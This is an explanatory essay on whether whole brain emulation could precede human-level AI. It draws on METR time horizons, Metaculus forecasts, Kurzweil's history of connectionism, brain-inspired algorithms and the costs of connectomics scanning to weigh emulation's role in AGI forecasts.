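AI developers have meanwhile built general systems by training large networks on text, images and the results of the networks' own attempts at problems. None of the leading systems contains a scanned piece of cortex. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Most of these tasks involve software, so the results don't show that a system can do every kind of work a person does.

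Current forecasts put human-level AI well before human brain emulation. In July 2026, the Metaculus list of questions on general AI gave October 2032 as the date for the "first general AI system", 41 years before the site's date for a human brain emulation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. A company's target is weak evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) that agents could do the engineering for two research projects, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results. Still, even if OpenAI met its target 15 years late, that would be before almost any plausible date for a human connectome.

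In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 1 per cent chance that brain emulation will be the first successful route to human-level AI (*Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 2016). This slightly understates the case for scanning, because Metaculus will count the question as ambiguous if neither an emulation nor human-level AI exists by 2060. The forecast therefore leaves out the futures in which scanning has the most time to catch up.

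A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It assumes human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and estimates that emulation with that AI's help would then take about six months if nearly everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. On this view, AI would come before emulation and supply the software for it, which is the reverse of the order the scanning argument needs. Many of the memo's figures are rough calculations made with an AI model, so they are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

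Forecasters on Metaculus were less optimistic about how much AI would help. In late 2024, 49 of them collectively gave a 1.5 per cent chance on the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI). However, the question concerns uploading a particular person, which is harder than running a generic brain, and individual answers varied widely.

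### Kurzweil credits a different route

Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029. But in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he attributes recent progress to connectionism, in which a network of simple units learns from examples. He contrasts it with programs such as CYC, for which people write the rules. Rules interact, so a program with n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which something could go wrong, which is 31 for five rules and 1,023 for ten. Past some point, each rule added to fix one mistake is likely to cause several more.

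His history of connectionism starts long before anyone had mapped a connectome. In 1964, while still at school, he visited the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose one-layer network, the Perceptron, could recognise printed letters but did badly when their size or typeface changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding more layers should solve the problem, but died in 1971 before he could test this. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a one-layer network cannot do some simple tasks, such as telling whether all the lines in a drawing are connected, and most of the funding for connectionist research disappeared.

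Kurzweil argues that connectionism was sound but needed more computing power and more examples than anyone had. By his figures, a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computation in 2016 as in 1969. He compares it to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which had to wait for lighter and stronger materials. He acknowledges that the basic method, though loosely inspired by the brain, came before people understood in detail how biological networks are organised.

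He then compares deep learning with the cortex and argues that deep learning is recreating the cortex's powers. He may be right about the resemblance, but engineers did not develop deep learning by reading the design from a brain scan. His account therefore supports his forecast for AI but counts against brain scanning, the route he stressed in 2005.

### What brains might still teach AI developers

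Some forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute's definition is demanding and requires AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On that schedule, neuroscientists would have more than two decades to learn something useful from wiring diagrams, even if nobody copied a human brain.

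AI developers probably have something to learn from the brain, because people need far less text than AI systems do. A child might hear 100 million words by the age of about 12. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on over 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because the child also sees, touches and experiments, starts with a brain that evolution has prepared, and learns far fewer languages and subjects. Even so, a method that closed a small part of the gap would be valuable wherever data are scarce.

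Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2014 papers on the cortex's building blocks, is one of the strongest current advocates of looking for such a method in the brain. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in December 2025, he suggested that AI researchers have paid too little attention to the brain's inborn objectives. Evolution may have given animals many specific learning signals that tell the cortex what to learn and when. Maps that show molecules as well as wiring could help trace these signals. Structural scans are well suited to this work, although they would not on their own show what makes a signal rise or fall. Marblestone has an interest in the answer because he runs Convergent Research, which helped launch E11 Bio.

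The brain's low energy use is a weaker reason to scan it. The LessWrong memo estimates that running one emulation in real time would take around 20,000 high-end graphics processors. At up to 700 watts each, they would draw up to 14 megawatts, as much as 700,000 human brains at about 20 watts each. At two dollars per processor-hour, they would cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation on present-day chips would therefore lose most of the brain's efficiency. Developers who want to save energy may learn more by studying how neurons work as physical devices and building different chips.

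Researchers have measured some gains from copying features of the brain. In 2020 Dapello and colleagues added a fixed first stage, designed to match measurements from the primary visual cortex of monkeys, to several image-recognition networks. The networks did about 18 per cent better on a combined test of corrupted and deliberately misleading images, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. In 2017 Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha used the layout of the fly's smell circuit to design a method for finding similar items in a large collection. The circuit spreads signals from about 50 types of input over some 2,000 cells, each of which samples only a few inputs, and then silences all but the most active 5 per cent. Their method found similar items more accurately than a standard one.

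The fly example is a small but real case of extracting an algorithm from a brain's wiring. Neither team needed a whole-brain scan, though, and both improved performance on a narrow task. Nobody appears to have published a comparable gain for a leading language model.

Schons sees a broader use for emulations, as tools for discovering how nature solves computational problems so that engineers can use the solutions elsewhere. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats this possibility as a danger, because partial emulations would give AI developers new capabilities before anyone had a complete emulation. This is plausible for partial models that reveal a better learning method, but the argument so far lacks a measured example. The LessWrong memo instead estimates that spending 100 million dollars on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day, because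 neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. That estimate extrapolates from the recent past, so it would miss a rare but major discovery.

### Where AI speeds up scanning

AI helps connectomics most with tracing and proofreading. PATHFINDER has already cut the expected proofreading for a mouse brain about 80-fold according to Asimov Press, or about 28-fold compared with Wellcome's estimate. Better software could remove most of what is left. But on Wellcome's figures, even free proofreading would cut the total cost of a mouse map only 7- to 20-fold, leaving about $1.1 billion for imaging and computer processing. To save more, laboratories would have to make those steps cheaper.

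| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time or equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons | Almost all the human labour | Checking a sample of the results |
| Preparing tissue | The choice of recipes and the control of robots | Soaking, setting, swelling and staining |
| Imaging | Focusing and detecting bad images | Building and running enough microscopes |
| Finding learning rules | The choice of experiments and the fitting of models | Growing neurons and waiting for them to learn |
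| Testing a copy | The analysis of its behaviour | Experiments on living animals for comparison |

The LessWrong memo estimates the labour needed to scan a human brain in one year. Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre. Each block would take four to five days to process, mostly waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in, with about an hour and a half of hands-on work. The hands-on work adds up to 1.8 million hours, or 900 person-years, before any extra rounds of staining. Robots could do much of it, but they would have to be built first.

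The plan also needs about 16,000 microscopes. Even that number depends on combining LICONN's tissue preparation with optics that collect images 56 times faster, and nobody has demonstrated that combination. At the speed LICONN has reached, a one-year scan would take about 900,000 microscopes. AI might help design faster ones, but factories would still have to make them.

Measurements of living cells are harder to speed up. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature enough to be useful for studying learning. An AI system could plan thousands of experiments to run in parallel, but it could not make a week-long change happen in an hour. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what someone copying a brain would need. Even the Carboncopies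 Foundation, which promotes emulation, acknowledges that recording from whole living brains has also lagged behind structural imaging.

Schons gives further reasons to doubt that AI will greatly shorten his timeline. The work has dozens of sequential steps, any of which can fail. Much of the skill comes from years of lab work and isn't written down. Research on human brain tissue also raises ethical questions that take time to settle. And biologists might find that a model needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, which would require many more rounds of staining.

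### The weight left for a forecast

The possibility of copying a brain barely changes AI forecasts for the next 20 years. Even Schons, the most optimistic of the recent forecasters, does not expect a human emulation until the late 2040s, and then only if earlier projects succeed. Researchers could extract a useful principle from brain scans sooner, because that requires much less tissue, but nobody has a schedule for that kind of discovery. A forecaster can include it among the many ideas that might speed up AI research, without giving it a separate date.

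Brain emulation matters more to forecasts for late in the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that AGI will exist before 2100, and so a 20 per cent chance that it will take longer. The neuroscientists' estimates put the chance of a human emulation at 10 per cent by 2075 and 50 per cent by 2125, and a straight line between the two gives about 30 per cent by 2100. If the experts' forecast left out emulation entirely, including it would cut the chance of a longer wait from 20 per cent to 14 per cent. Someone who trusts Schons's dates might give emulation an 80 per cent chance by 2100, which would cut the chance of a longer wait to 4 per cent.

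These calculations probably overstate the effect. Some of the experts must have considered emulation already, and the two routes are not independent. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2100, the likely reasons include a war, a collapse in research funding or a long ban on powerful computers, and most of these would delay brain scanning too. Scanning would also get less help from AI in that future. The dates that assume rapid automation are therefore the wrong ones to use for scanning as a last resort, since it would matter in that role only if AI research had stalled.
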